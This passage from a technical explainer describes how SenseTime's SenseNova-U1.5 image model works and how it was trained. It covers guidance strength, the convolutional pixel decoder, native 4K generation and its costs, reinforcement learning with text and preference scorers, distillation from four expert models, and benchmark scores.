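With the prompt as an ordinary input, the pictures tend to follow it too loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, which *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance of Flow Matching via Manifold Projection* (2026) credits to Ho and Salimans (2021) and calls the dominant method. The program computes one velocity with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. At U1.5's default strength of 4, the formula is:

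v = v(no prompt) + 4 × [v(prompt) − v(no prompt)]

A strength of 1 would give the ordinary velocity with the prompt. In the running example, suppose the velocity is −1.02 with the prompt and −1.00 without it. At a strength of 4, the guided velocity is −1.00 + 4 × (−0.02) = −1.08. The network's prediction for the clean picture is 0.520 with the prompt and 0.525 without it, and guidance lowers it to 0.505.

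Each step therefore needs two passes through the network. Both passes start with the same noisy tokens, but the tokens attend to different cached text, so their vectors differ from the first layer on. Fifty steps take 100 passes, and SenseTime can run the two passes of a step at the same time on separate processors. The software skips the second pass at a strength of 1, as it does with the 8-step adapter.

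Editing adds a source picture, so U1's full formula has a separate strength for text (γ) and for images (γ_img):

v = v(nothing) + γ_img × [v(image) − v(nothing)] + γ × [v(image and text) − v(image)]

SenseTime got the best results with γ = 4 and γ_img = 1. At these values, v(nothing) cancels out and the formula becomes:

v = v(image) + 4 × [v(image and text) − v(image)]

Editing then also takes two passes per step. Both use the source photograph but only one uses the instruction, so guidance strengthens the requested change and makes the model less likely to return the photograph unaltered. *SenseNova-U1* concludes that the model already makes good use of source photographs and mainly needs help following text. A user can still raise γ_img, but most other values require a third pass.

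This only works if the network can make sensible predictions when the text or the image is missing. SenseTime therefore removed the text from a random 10% of U1's training examples, and both text and images from another 10%, so one network learned to predict with text and images, with images alone, and with neither.

vLLM's *SenseNova-U1-8B-MoT*, a documentation page, lists the default settings for U1. DiffSynth-Studio gives the same values for U1.5 where it covers them:

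| Setting | Default | Documented for |
|---|---|---|
| Picture size | 2,048 × 2,048 | U1 and U1.5 |
| Steps | 50 | U1 and U1.5 |
| Text guidance | 4.0 | U1 and U1.5 |
| Timestep shift | 3.0 | U1 and U1.5 |
| Image guidance | 1.0 | U1 |
| Lower limit on 1 − t | 0.02 | U1 |
| Renormalisation of guidance | none | U1 |

### Too much guidance

The SenseNova team warns in the U1.5 model card that some prompts produce oversaturated colours or too much fine detail, and says that lowering the guidance strength often helps.

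A likely reason is that the formula can push colour values out of range. Suppose a prompt asks for a red car, and the network predicts a red value of 0.6 for some pixel without the prompt and 0.8 with it. Guidance at strength 4 turns this into 0.6 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.4, although the brightest possible red is 1. Unless later steps correct the excess, the program cuts the value off at 1, and the car comes out a flat, glaring red. Guidance also exaggerates the contrast between neighbouring pixels, which can make skin or foliage look harsh.

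Guidance strength affects other models similarly. *Particle Dynamics of Flow Matching and Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) shows pictures of goldfinches generated at different strengths. Weak guidance gave birds that were hard to recognise, moderate guidance improved them, and very strong guidance oversaturated them. Lowering the strength in U1.5 may therefore also make the picture follow the prompt less closely.

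Renormalisation is another way to limit the damage. In the "global" form, the program checks whether guidance has made the whole picture's velocity larger than the ordinary velocity with the prompt, and if so scales it back to that size. This limits the overall push, but individual colours can still overshoot. According to the U1 report, SenseTime used global renormalisation, but the sample commands in SenseNova's *Examples*, published with U1's code, turn it off. Those commands may therefore produce stronger colours than the report's method.

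Guiding only part of the process may also work. In a 20-step test with another image generator, *Particle Dynamics* found that dropping guidance after step 12 or 16 barely changed the FID, while dropping it after step 6 made the pictures noticeably worse. vLLM's code has an option to stop guidance early, which would avoid the second pass in the later steps. U1.5 would probably save less computation than that test suggests, because its schedule puts most of the steps in the early part of the process, where guidance matters most.

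## How the model writes out 4K images

After the last of the 42 layers, each visual token is a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the pixel decoder turns into a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. It does this at every drawing step, because every step needs a prediction of the whole clean picture. SenseTime replaced this part of the network for U1.5 because U1's version could leave a visible grid in the image.

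### The grid in U1's pictures

U1's decoder was a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) with two layers, which processed each token separately, without access to neighbouring tokens. According to vLLM's code, the first layer turned a token's 4,096 numbers into another 4,096, and the second turned those into the 3,072 colour values of the patch.

Neighbouring patches exchange information through attention in every layer. But after the last attention operation, each token goes through the rest of the final layer and the MLP on its own, so nothing evens out small errors that arise there. In a plain blue sky, one patch may come out two or three levels out of 255 lighter than the next. That difference would be hard to see at a single border, but a 2,048 by 2,048 pixel image has 63 vertical and 63 horizontal borders, evenly spaced, and people notice regular patterns easily.

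The technical report *SenseNova-U1* mentions the problem when describing reinforcement learning, a late training stage that uses scores for finished pictures to adjust the model. To limit the grid, the developers froze the MLP and the last three layers of the generation branch during this stage. The scores covered legible text, style and general appeal. Only the score for general appeal could have fallen because of a faint grid, so the training put little pressure on the model to keep the borders clean.

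Freezing these parts did not fix the underlying weakness. According to the report, the likely cause is that patches are decoded separately. The proposed fix is to replace the MLP with pixel-shuffle modules and two convolutional layers, which SenseTime did in U1.5.

### A decoder that mixes neighbouring patches

Pixel shuffle trades the length of the vectors for a finer grid. Take two neighbouring tokens, A and B, with four numbers each. Pixel shuffle by a factor of 2 spreads each token's numbers over a block of two by two cells:

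| From A | From A | From B | From B |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 |
| a3 | a4 | b3 | b4 |

The grid is now twice as wide and twice as high, and each cell holds one number instead of four. Pixel shuffle has no weights and does no arithmetic.

The convolutions between the shuffles mix the tokens' values. A 3 by 3 convolution computes each cell's new value from that cell and its eight neighbours, including any that came from another token. Suppose all of A's numbers are 10 and all of B's are 16, so each row reads 10, 10, 16, 16, with a jump of 6 at the border. If the convolution averaged each cell with its neighbours, and the same values continued on all sides, the row would become 10, 12, 14, 16. The real convolutions use weights learned in training, so they can smooth the border in a sky and still keep the edge of a roof sharp.

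*SenseNova-U1*, DiffSynth-Studio's documentation page, confirms that U1.5 has a convolutional decoder with pixel shuffle. vLLM's code includes one under the name ConvDecoder, as an alternative to the MLP, and ComfyUI Wiki uses the same name for U1.5's decoder. The sizes in vLLM's code therefore very probably apply to U1.5. For a picture of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels they give:

| Stage | Grid | Numbers per cell | Pixels covered by each cell |
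|---|---|---|---|
| Finished tokens | 128 × 128 | 4,096 | 32 × 32 |
| Pixel shuffle by 2 | 256 × 256 | 1,024 | 16 × 16 |
| 3 × 3 convolution, then GELU | 256 × 256 | 1,024 | 16 × 16 |
| Pixel shuffle by 2 | 512 × 512 | 256 | 8 × 8 |
| 3 × 3 convolution | 512 × 512 | 192 | 8 × 8 |
| Pixel shuffle by 8 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 3 | 1 |

The three numbers left at the end are the red, green and blue values of one pixel.

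Every pixel now depends on its own token and at least one adjoining token, but never on tokens further away. The decoder can therefore repair borders, but the 42 layers still determine the overall composition. No convolution follows the last shuffle, so the decoder still writes out separate blocks, now 8 by 8 pixels. Adjacent blocks share six of the nine cells that feed each one, so a visible jump between them is much less likely than in U1, though still possible.

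The new decoder is also smaller, with about 9.9 million parameters in its two convolutions, compared with 29.4 million in the MLP. It needs about 1.5 times as many multiplications per token because it applies the same weights at several positions, but that is still a tiny part of the model's total computation.

ComfyUI Wiki reported that the change greatly reduces grid patterns in the Preview and makes the model more robust when users train it further, but gave no measurements for either benefit. The second makes sense, since further training brought out the grid in U1. SenseNova's model card for the full release lists excessive fine detail among the remaining faults, but not grids.

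### What "native 4K" means

U1.5 generates 4K images natively, so it does not need an upscaler, a separate program that enlarges a smaller picture by filling in plausible detail, usually without knowing the prompt. DiffSynth-Studio's code keeps the noisy picture as full-size pixels from the first step to the last. The decoder enlarges the grid of token vectors, not a small finished picture.

The advantage should be greatest for small print. A letter 24 pixels high in a 2,048-pixel poster fits inside a single patch. In the same poster at 4,096 pixels, the letter is 48 pixels high and spreads over several patches, so the network has more tokens to form its shape. An upscaler can sharpen a misshapen letter, but it generally can't identify which letter the prompt specified.

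On televisions and monitors, "4K" usually means 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, but developers of image models also use it for squares of 4,096 by 4,096. News coverage of U1.5, such as TechNode's *SenseTime open sources 8B multimodal model with native 4K image output* (2026), repeated the term without giving dimensions.

U1.5 cannot produce an image at exactly the 4K television size of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, because both sides must be multiples of 32 and 2,160 is not. vLLM rounds a request for that size to 3,840 by 2,176 and logs a warning. DiffSynth-Studio requires the user to enter multiples of 32, as does SGLang, another open-source program for running models. To fill a 4K screen exactly, a user can generate the 3,840 by 2,176 image and crop 16 rows of pixels.

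For editing, "native 4K" applies only to the output, at least in vLLM's version. Its code shrinks any source picture larger than 2,048 by 2,048 pixels in total area to at most that area before the network processes it. If a user changes the colour of a jacket in a 4,096 by 4,096 photograph and keeps the output at that size, the network receives only a quarter as many pixels as the original had. It has to generate the finest detail itself, even in areas that should stay the same.

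### What a 4K picture costs

A 4,096 by 4,096 pixel image has four times as many tokens as a 2,048 by 2,048 one and sixteen times as many attention pairs. zerogpu-hacking measured U1.5 at the smaller size and found that attention took about 14% of a layer's computing time. That part should grow with the number of pairs and the rest roughly with the number of tokens, so each step at the larger size should take about 5.7 times as much work (0.86 × 4 + 0.14 × 16).

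The developers used a 48-gigabyte partition of an Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, a graphics card for workstations and servers. Without their speed-up, a step took 1.19 seconds, so the default 50 steps would take about a minute at 2,048 by 2,048. The other times in this table are estimates scaled up from that figure:

| Picture size | Tokens | Attention pairs, relative to 2,048 × 2,048 | Total work, relative | Estimated time for 50 steps |
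|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 × 2,048 | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 1 minute |
| 3,840 × 2,176 | 8,160 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 minutes |
| 2,304 × 4,096 | 9,216 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 minutes |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,384 | 16 | 5.7 | 5.6 minutes |

Memory is less of an obstacle. zerogpu-hacking's peak memory use was only about 2 gigabytes above the size of the weights. If that extra memory grows with the number of tokens, the largest square image would need 8 or 9 gigabytes on top of the weights, and the model would still fit on the same partition.

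The model card gives no figure for its claim of more efficient 4K generation. Because the full release kept the Preview's architecture, each pass through the network at a given image size should take as much computation as before, so any gain would have to come from fewer passes or faster software. The 8-step adapter cuts the number of passes from 100 to 8, and DiffSynth-Studio estimates that this makes generation roughly 12 times faster. At that rate, the largest square image would take about half a minute on the same hardware. However, DiffSynth-Studio's example for the adapter is 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, and an image made in so few steps may not look as good at four times the area.

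### How well the evidence supports 4K

The software's ability to run at 4K is weak evidence of image quality at that size, because U1's software also accepted sizes SenseTime had not trained the model on. Image generators often repeat objects or lose the overall layout when a user asks for pictures much larger than those in the training data.

SenseTime trained U1 to generate images with an area of up to 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. Its understanding branch was trained on images of up to 4,096 by 4,096, so the model family had some training on large grids before U1.5. The limit for generation may have been lower partly to save compute. Most of U1's early training in image generation used sequences of at most 16,384 tokens, and a single 4,096 by 4,096 image would have filled one, leaving no room for the prompt.

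SenseNova's guide *Examples*, published with U1's code, lists the image sizes used in training, which all have about the same area as a 2,048-pixel square. SenseNova warns that quality may drop at other sizes. SGLang's SenseNova guide, which covers U1.5, adds one size to this list, a portrait format of 2,304 by 4,096 pixels labelled "4K". It gives the other non-square sizes in both orientations, but includes no landscape version of the 4K format and no 4,096-pixel square.

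The same guide says that "SenseNova-U1" was trained around the 2K tier, and repeats the warning about other sizes. The sentence names the older model and closely matches the one in *Examples*, so SGLang's developers may have copied it without checking whether it still applied. The added format suggests that SenseTime trained or at least tested U1.5 at that size. But neither the guide nor the model card gives U1.5's training sizes, and the card's example uses 2,048 by 2,048.

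The supplement to *UltraFlux* (2026), a paper on another native 4K system, argues that reliable 4K output in many formats requires designing the training data, the way the model represents positions, the VAE's compression and the training objective together. U1.5 has no VAE and instead uses large patches to keep the number of tokens manageable.

Handling token positions should not be very difficult either. U1's tallest training format, 1,152 by 3,456 pixels, already had 108 rows of tokens, and the portrait 4K format has 128. The large square format is a bigger change, since it has 128 rows and 128 columns, while U1's square format had 64 of each. The training data matter most, but the guide and the model card don't describe them.

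The strength of the starting noise is also unclear. U1's training set the noise scale by image size, up to 8, and the same rule would give 12 for the portrait 4K format and 16 for the large square. But vLLM's code caps the scale at a value read from a settings file that comes with the model's weights, or at 10 if the file doesn't specify one. Neither SGLang's guide nor the model card gives the cap for U1.5.

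A low cap would matter because it weakens the early steps, when the model determines the composition. At any point in the schedule, the ratio of noise to picture is proportional to the noise scale times the timestep shift. With a cap of 8, the large square would start with half the full amount of noise under the rule, so the default shift of 3 would give the same ratio as a shift of 1.5 with full noise. Raising the shift to 6 would restore the ratio. This adjustment is calculated from the formula and untested, and it would be unnecessary if SenseTime raised the cap for U1.5.

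Published trials mostly stop at the 2K tier. zerogpu-hacking checked six picture formats of 3,888 to 4,096 tokens, all from the older list. SGLang's guide reports timings on two processors but gives the image size for only one, 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. ComfyUI Wiki shows a densely lettered cola advertisement as an example of the Preview's high-resolution output, but doesn't give its dimensions. A picture chosen for display is also weak evidence of how often the model succeeds.

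For now, the 2K formats are the safest choice in U1.5, and 2,304 by 4,096 is the 4K size with the best documented support. The large square is more experimental. Trying a prompt at 2,048 by 2,048 first can save time, since a failed attempt at that size takes about a minute instead of nearly six.

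## How the model was trained

SenseTime trained U1.5 in roughly the same order as U1, starting with understanding, then image generation, then both together. The biggest change was at the end, when SenseTime trained four specialised versions of the model and combined their skills in a single model. *SenseNova-U1* describes the early stages more fully, including token counts that the U1.5 report leaves out.

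### The stages of U1

U1 went through about 3.45 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning began:

| Stage | Branch in training | Steps | Width of generated squares, in pixels | Tokens (trillions) | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding warm-up | Understanding | 120,000 | none | 0.75 | Understanding only |
| Generation pre-training, phase 1 | Generation | 120,000 | 256 to 512 | 0.25 | Text-to-image only |
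| Generation pre-training, phase 2 | Generation | 60,000 | 512 to 2,048 | 0.25 | Text-to-image only |
| Generation pre-training, phase 3 | Generation | 120,000 | 512 to 2,048 | 0.88 | 56% text-to-image, 37% editing, 7% interleaved |
| Joint mid-training | Both | 84,000 | 512 to 2,048 | 1.19 | 33% understanding, 37% text-to-image, 24% editing, 6% interleaved |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Both | 9,000 | 512 to 2,048 | 0.13 | Same as in joint mid-training |

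Text-to-image data pair a picture with a description. Interleaved data alternate between text and pictures, as an illustrated recipe does.

The warm-up started from NEO. The developers retrained the modified attention layers, then trained the whole understanding branch on images of up to 4,096 by 4,096 pixels.

SenseTime then froze the understanding branch and trained the generation branch to generate images using its keys and values. Freezing probably also protected what the understanding branch had learned, since an untrained generator makes huge errors and correcting them could have damaged it. The first phase used small images because they have fewer tokens and so take less compute to process. Editing was added only in the third phase, once the model could generate images.

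Joint mid-training used more tokens than any other stage and trained both branches. The report says the model had nearly converged by step 40,000 of 84,000. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) kept the same mixture of tasks but used better examples, mostly instructions paired with good responses. During SFT, the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model's weights, fell to zero.

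### Why text errors count for a tenth

In the two joint stages, the total error is 0.1 times the text error plus the image error. The text error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token, so a probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69. The image error is the squared velocity difference from flow matching.

The text and image errors have different units, so text's influence depends on the size of each error as well as on the weights. Suppose the text error is 0.69 and the image error is 0.20. With equal weights, text would supply 78% of the total. SenseTime's weights reduce the text error to a tenth, or 0.069, which is 26% of the new total of 0.269.

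*SenseNova-U1.5* keeps the same ratio, explaining that it preserves the model's existing understanding and puts more emphasis on image generation, the harder task. The emphasis on generation is easy to follow, but it is less obvious how the ratio preserves understanding. Text errors never change the generation branch, because words cannot use noisy tokens, while image errors can change both branches. A low weight for text therefore gives image errors more influence over the understanding branch relative to text errors. U1's understanding did stay stable in joint training, but the ratio may not be the reason.

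### Choosing and describing the pictures

About 40% of U1's text-to-image collection showed nature, 27% people and 21% design work such as posters. The rest included synthetic pictures and other text-heavy material. SenseTime filtered out pictures with basic technical faults, removed duplicates, had a vision-language model (a model that reads images and writes text) describe each picture, and then filtered again for quality. The new descriptions matter because the text next to a picture on a web page often gives little information about what the picture shows.

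Each image-editing example needs a source picture, an instruction and a result. U1's examples came mostly from the web, and SenseTime checked each one by splitting its instruction into what should change and what should not. For "make the jacket blue", the jacket's colour should change while the face and background stay the same. SenseTime also compared each result with its source to check for physical consistency.

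For understanding, SenseTime mainly used its earlier SenseNova V6.5 data. It rewrote questions to make them more varied and demanding, regenerated all the answers, and discarded those that were wrong or described things not in the picture. For the reasoning part of the fine-tuning set, it kept questions of medium difficulty, which it says are the most effective for learning.

### Learning from scores

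Up to this point, the model learned by copying given examples. For qualities such as legible lettering or an attractive composition, SenseTime then used reinforcement learning, in which the model draws its own pictures and a program scores them. U1's version follows a method called Flow-GRPO. One round works like this:

1. The program takes 48 prompts and has the model draw 16 pictures for each, or 768 in all. It uses only 10 drawing steps per picture to save time.
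2. It adds some random noise during drawing. The usual process is deterministic once the starting noise is fixed, so it leaves nothing to explore. With noise, each step has a probability that training can raise or lower.
3. It scores every finished picture, subtracts the average score for that prompt and divides by the standard deviation of the 16 scores.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the steps behind above-average pictures become more likely and those behind below-average pictures less likely. A small penalty discourages the model from moving far from where it started.

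The comparison within each group of 16 corrects for prompt difficulty. A poster with sixty words nearly always scores lower than a sign with three, even if the model did well on the poster.

The score for text is the overlap between the words in the prompt and the words that PaddleOCR, a text-recognition program, finds in the picture. It divides the number of words in common by the number in the two lists combined, counting repeated words separately. *SenseNova-U1.5* specifies that it counts whole words in English and single characters in Chinese, after ignoring case, punctuation and spacing. Here is how a bakery sign that should read "FRESH BREAD DAILY" would score:

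| Text in the picture | In common | Combined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRESH BREAD DAILY | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| FRESH BREAD | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| FRESH BREAD DAILY DAILY | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| FRESH BREAD DAILV | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| DAILY BREAD FRESH | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

If 12 of the 16 pictures are correct and four lack the word "DAILY", the average is 0.92 and the standard deviation is 0.14. Each correct picture then gets a value of about +0.6 and each faulty one about −1.7, so training strongly discourages the omission. If all 16 are correct, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

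As the table also shows, a misspelled word carries a larger penalty than a missing one, because it counts as both a missing word and an extra one. There is no penalty for wrong word order, which SenseTime accepts because text-recognition programs often read the parts of a crowded poster out of order.

U1 trained on the text score alone for 600 rounds, or about 460,000 pictures. Training gradually added harder picture sizes over the first 200 rounds. Each size had a difficulty between 0 and 1, based on its shape and number of pixels. By the report's formula, a size with difficulty 0.9 would first appear after round 120 and reach its normal frequency at round 180.

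Training alternated between text prompts and general prompts for another 1,600 rounds, or 1.2 million pictures. When a text prompt also asked for a style, a vision-language model graded the style from 1 to 4. The program rescaled the grade to between 0 and 1 and added half of it to the text score. For general prompts, the program scored pictures with HPSv3, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer.

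*SenseNova-U1* notes that the HPSv3 rounds tended to favour darker backgrounds and did little for text accuracy. The backgrounds probably darkened because HPSv3 rates dark, dramatic pictures slightly higher. Such a small bias hardly matters for ranking a few pictures, but HPSv3 scored about half of the 1.2 million pictures, so the model had many chances to learn to raise its score by making pictures darker.

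After reinforcement learning, SenseTime distilled U1 for speed.

### What U1.5 did differently before reinforcement learning

The generation branch of U1.5 is not a further-trained version of U1's. According to *SenseNova-U1.5*, the developers started it from random weights next to an already trained understanding branch. It then received 465,000 steps of generation pre-training, compared with 300,000 for U1:

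| Stage of U1.5 | Steps | Width of generated squares, in pixels | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation pre-training, phase 1 | 180,000 | 256 to 1,024 | Text-to-image only |
| Generation pre-training, phase 2 | 100,000 | 512 to 4,096 | Text-to-image only |
| Generation pre-training, phase 3 | 185,000 | 512 to 4,096 | 60% text-to-image, 30% editing, 10% interleaved |
| Joint mid-training | 80,000 | 512 to 4,096 | 30% understanding, 40% text-to-image, 20% editing, 10% interleaved |
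| Supervised fine-tuning | 10,500 | 512 to 4,096 | Similar to joint mid-training |

The percentages that the report prints for supervised fine-tuning add up to 110%, so at least one of them is a mistake.

This table shows that SenseTime trained the model at 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, which the guides for running U1.5 leave unclear. From the second phase on, a training sequence could hold 20,480 tokens, enough for a picture of that size and about 4,000 tokens of other material. SenseTime also extended the network's noise-scale input to this size. That suggests the starting noise follows the usual rule up to a σ of 16, in which case users shouldn't need a different timestep shift at 4K. This size is therefore better supported than the guides suggest, although training at it doesn't guarantee good pictures.

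From phase 3 on, SenseTime added a perceptual error called LPIPS, with a weight of 0.1. LPIPS runs the predicted picture and the real one through a separate, pretrained image-recognition network and compares the resulting features. A pixel-by-pixel comparison gives about the same error to a green blur as to grass with slightly shifted blades, while LPIPS gives the blur a larger error. U1.5 was therefore trained with the help of a pretrained vision network, although it works without one.

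SenseTime also expanded the training data, adding about 59 million text-image pairs from 78 sources. By volume, 88% of the training pictures had more pixels than a 1,024 × 1,024 image, and 64% had more than a 2,048 × 2,048 image. Their descriptions ranged from a few tags to long paragraphs, which should help the model handle both short and detailed prompts. For pictures containing text, SenseTime checked that the text in the description matched the text in the picture. It also made synthetic pictures for rare subjects, complicated layouts and text-heavy designs.

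SenseTime's work on the editing data began with the July Preview. According to ComfyUI Wiki, the company extensively cleaned, filtered and synthesised the data, improved the balance of Chinese and English, and covered more cases with one or several reference pictures. According to the September report, the editing collection has about 38 million examples. About 43% are general edits, 42% are infographic edits with control over position, and 15% use reference pictures, up to ten per example. For some infographics, a program drew both the "before" and the "after" pictures, so the two differ only in the intended change, which is rare in pairs of pictures from the web.

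SenseTime also points out that U1.5 follows long, structured prompts well even though its image-generation data contain few of them. The company takes this as a sign that planning skills carry over from understanding to image generation. That may be right, but the understanding branch started from a language model that had presumably been trained on a lot of structured text, so it's hard to tell how much joint training contributed.

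### Four experts

After supervised fine-tuning, SenseTime trained four expert versions of U1.5, each for a different area. ComfyUI Wiki listed three areas in August because it counted text and infographics as one.

| Expert | How the program scores its pictures | Training material |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | HPSv3++ or the text score, in alternating rounds | About 280,000 prompts, plus text prompts |
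| Text | Text score | About 60,000 Chinese and English prompts |
| Infographics | Text score, then pairs of better and worse pictures, then HPSv3++ or the text score in alternating rounds | The text and aesthetics prompts, plus about 120,000 pairs |
| Editing | Lowest of up to five grades from a vision-language model | About 120,000 edits |

HPSv3++ is a newer preference scorer. Its developers accounted for the way a model's images change during training, which SenseTime expects will make the scorer harder to exploit. The report doesn't mention U1's dark backgrounds when it describes HPSv3++, so it's unclear whether the new scorer fixed them.

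SenseTime alternates between the two scores when training the aesthetics expert, because training for beauty alone can make lettering worse. It also removed aesthetics prompts whose pictures all scored about the same, since the model learns almost nothing from such prompts.

For the aesthetics and text experts, SenseTime had the model generate each image in 30 steps but corrected only five consecutive steps, chosen at random from the first ten. With a timestep shift of 3, the first ten steps bring t only to 0.14. Training therefore focused on the very noisy early steps, when the model sets the composition and the rough layout of any text.

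The infographics expert had the longest training sequence. It first had extra mid-training on more carefully balanced infographic data, aimed especially at small print. After a first round of reinforcement learning on text, it was trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of pictures in which one is better than the other. This method raises the probability of the better picture relative to the worse one, without needing a score for either.

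For the editing expert, a vision-language model grades how well the picture follows the instruction, how well the edited part fits in, the overall quality, and how well the rest of the picture is preserved. If the instruction involves text, it grades the lettering too. The lowest grade becomes the score, so high grades can't make up for a low one. Suppose a user asks for a blue jacket, and the edit gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 on the first three criteria but 0.3 on the fourth because the person's face changed. The score is 0.3, while the average would be 0.73.

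### How distillation combines the experts

SenseTime trained a single student model to imitate all four experts. Four separate models would be awkward to use. If the experts differ only in their generation branches, storing all four would take about 33 billion parameters for generation instead of 8.2 billion. The software would also need a router to send each request to the right expert, and some requests would suit more than one, such as a poster that needs both fine lettering and a good composition.

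In ordinary distillation, a student model learns from examples that a teacher model has prepared. When the student later generates images on its own, an early mistake can leave it with a half-finished image unlike any it trained on, which leads to more mistakes. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the teacher correct the student's own attempts, as *Any-OPD* (2026) describes it. According to *DreOPD* (2026), the method came from language models, where a stronger model corrected text that the student had written. Flow-OPD and DiffusionOPD then applied it to image generators, and DanceOPD used it to combine generating images from text with editing them.

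SenseTime's version for U1.5 works as follows:

1. The program picks one of the four skills for the current round, in a fixed rotation, along with the matching expert. The expert's weights stay frozen.
2. The student starts drawing a picture for a prompt from that skill, on a schedule of 30 steps without added noise.
3. At one selected step, the student and the expert each predict a velocity from the same noisy picture, prompt and time.
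4. The program squares the difference between the two velocities and adjusts the student to reduce it. It skips the remaining drawing steps, because it has no use for the finished picture.

In the earlier flow-matching example, the colour value was 0.775 at t = 0.75. If the student predicts a velocity of −1.08 and the expert predicts −0.98, their predicted clean values are 0.505 and 0.530. The error is the squared difference between the two velocities, (−1.08 + 0.98)², or 0.01. The program calculates this error for each of the 12.6 million colour values in a 2,048-pixel square. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, produces a single score per picture and doesn't identify which part of the picture was responsible for it.

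During training, the selected step moves from an average of about 29% of the way through the 30 steps to about 71%, so the student's training focuses on composition first and fine detail later. This may partly make up for the few late-stage examples in flow-matching training and for the experts' emphasis on the first ten steps.

For the three text-to-image experts, SenseTime compares velocities after applying guidance at a strength of 4, because users will run the model that way. For editing, it uses a strength of 1, which amounts to no guidance. DiffSynth-Studio's documentation page, *SenseNova-U1*, gives a default of 4 with no exception for editing, so the editing training doesn't match how people will typically use the model.

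Training took only 800 steps of 128 examples each, for a total of 102,400 examples, or 25,600 per skill. For prompts without a source image, it used nine aspect ratios and image areas of up to 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. SenseTime trained only the generation branch and froze that branch's last three layers and the pixel decoder.

The student can copy the experts' velocities in this way because they all share an architecture. *Any-OPD* says the method normally requires this and proposes a way around it for models from different families.

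### Does this avoid the conflict between rewards?

A developer who combines several scores into one must decide how much each counts. In U1's combined score, leaving one word off the bakery sign lowers the total by 0.33 and raising the style grade from 2 to 4 adds 0.33, so a model can drop a word, improve the style and end up with the same score. SenseTime had already reduced this problem in U1 by alternating between text and general prompts, but every round still updated the same weights. *SenseNova-U1.5* argues that training one model for everything can dilute the gains in each skill, and that the skills also need different settings.

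Training a separate expert for each skill allows each to have its own settings and avoids having to put legibility and beauty on a common scale. During distillation, each example has one teacher and one kind of error, measured in the same units for every skill. For a prompt requesting a poster full of text, the student learns to match the text expert's velocity, regardless of what the aesthetics expert would predict.

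Conflicts can still arise, since one student learns from four teachers. If two teachers predict velocities of −1.0 and −1.2 in situations that the student cannot tell apart, the student minimises the squared error by predicting −1.1, which matches neither. *DreOPD* warns that a student with several teachers tends to settle between them in this way. *Poly-OPD* (2026) adds that skills trained together can interfere destructively and develop at different speeds. U1.5 may suffer less from this because the prompt usually indicates which skill to use, but a request for a beautiful poster with a lot of small print falls near the boundary between skills. Two of SenseTime's experts also learned from alternating scores, so some of the old conflict remains within them.

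SenseTime supports its choice with this argument and with the finished model's test results. Those results can't separate the effect of distillation from the effects of more data, longer training and the new pixel decoder. A direct test would be to train the same fine-tuned model on all the scores together, with the same amount of computation, and compare it with the distilled one.

Other developers use similar methods but don't agree on where the student should start:

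- *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) works with five specialists in understanding images, all trained from one vision-language model. It first merges their weights to give the student a strong start, then uses the specialists as teachers.
- *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) starts from a model that has already had reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. Its developers found that this model was a good all-rounder, and they use experts in drawing and editing to improve it further.
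- *Timing Matters Twice* (2026) starts from the unspecialised image generator SD3.5-Medium and uses teachers for aesthetics, text, and the objects and positions that GenEval tests. It also treats the choice of which drawing step to correct as important, as SenseTime does.

The second approach suggests that mixed rewards and distillation can work together. The U1.5 report's description of distillation doesn't specify which model the student started from. It was most likely the fine-tuned model from before the expert stage, because the experts presumably started from it too.

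### The two versions to download

SenseTime published versions of the model from two points in its training. SenseNova's model card labels SenseNova-U1.5-8B-MoT "RL", for reinforcement learning, and SenseNova-U1.5-8B-MoT-SFT "Supervised fine-tuning". The label "RL" is a little misleading, since the final version's last training step was distillation from the experts.

The final and SFT versions have the same architecture and size. DiffSynth-Studio recommends the final version for making pictures and the SFT version as a starting point for further training or experiments. Because the SFT version stops just before the expert stage, anyone can measure the combined effect of the experts and distillation by running both versions on the same prompts. Measuring the effect of distillation alone would also require the four experts, but the model card lists only these two models.

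## Image quality and text rendering in tests

U1.5 scores 60.18 out of 100 on Qwen-Image-Bench, a test of image generation, compared with 47.14 for U1 and 55.20 for the Preview, according to ComfyUI Wiki. The score rose 13 points from U1 to U1.5 in four months, but more than half of that rise came from SenseTime having a language model rewrite the prompts for the two newer models and not for U1.

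### What Qwen-Image-Bench measures

*Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) describes a test that Li, Hu and colleagues developed at Alibaba with professional artists. The test has 1,000 prompts, half short and half long, each in Chinese and English. It covers five areas: technical quality, aesthetics, alignment with the prompt, fidelity to the real world, and creative generation, which includes design work and lettering.

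The five areas are divided into 56 points, such as anatomy, text accuracy and graphic design. For each point that applies to a picture, a judge model gives a grade of 0 for a clear defect, 1 for acceptable or 2 for excellent. The program converts these grades to 0, 60 and 100, then averages them in stages to score the five areas and then the whole picture. A picture graded 1 on every point therefore scores 60, but a model's average of 60 usually comes from a mix of excellent grades and clear defects.

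The judge is a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B that Li and colleagues trained on more than 130,000 examples. The examples were graded by 80 annotators with art-school degrees, who did not know which model made each picture. To check the judge, Li and colleagues had senior experts rate the output of 18 image models, then compared the experts' ranking with the judge's. The rank correlation was 0.92 for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English ones, where 1 means identical order.

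That is good agreement, but the 18 models' scores ranged from about 48 to 65 points. A judge can rank models spread that widely correctly and still be unreliable about two models a point apart. No SenseNova model was among the 18. Alibaba also makes image models, though its judge ranked the best of them only fifth.

### How much comes from prompt enhancement

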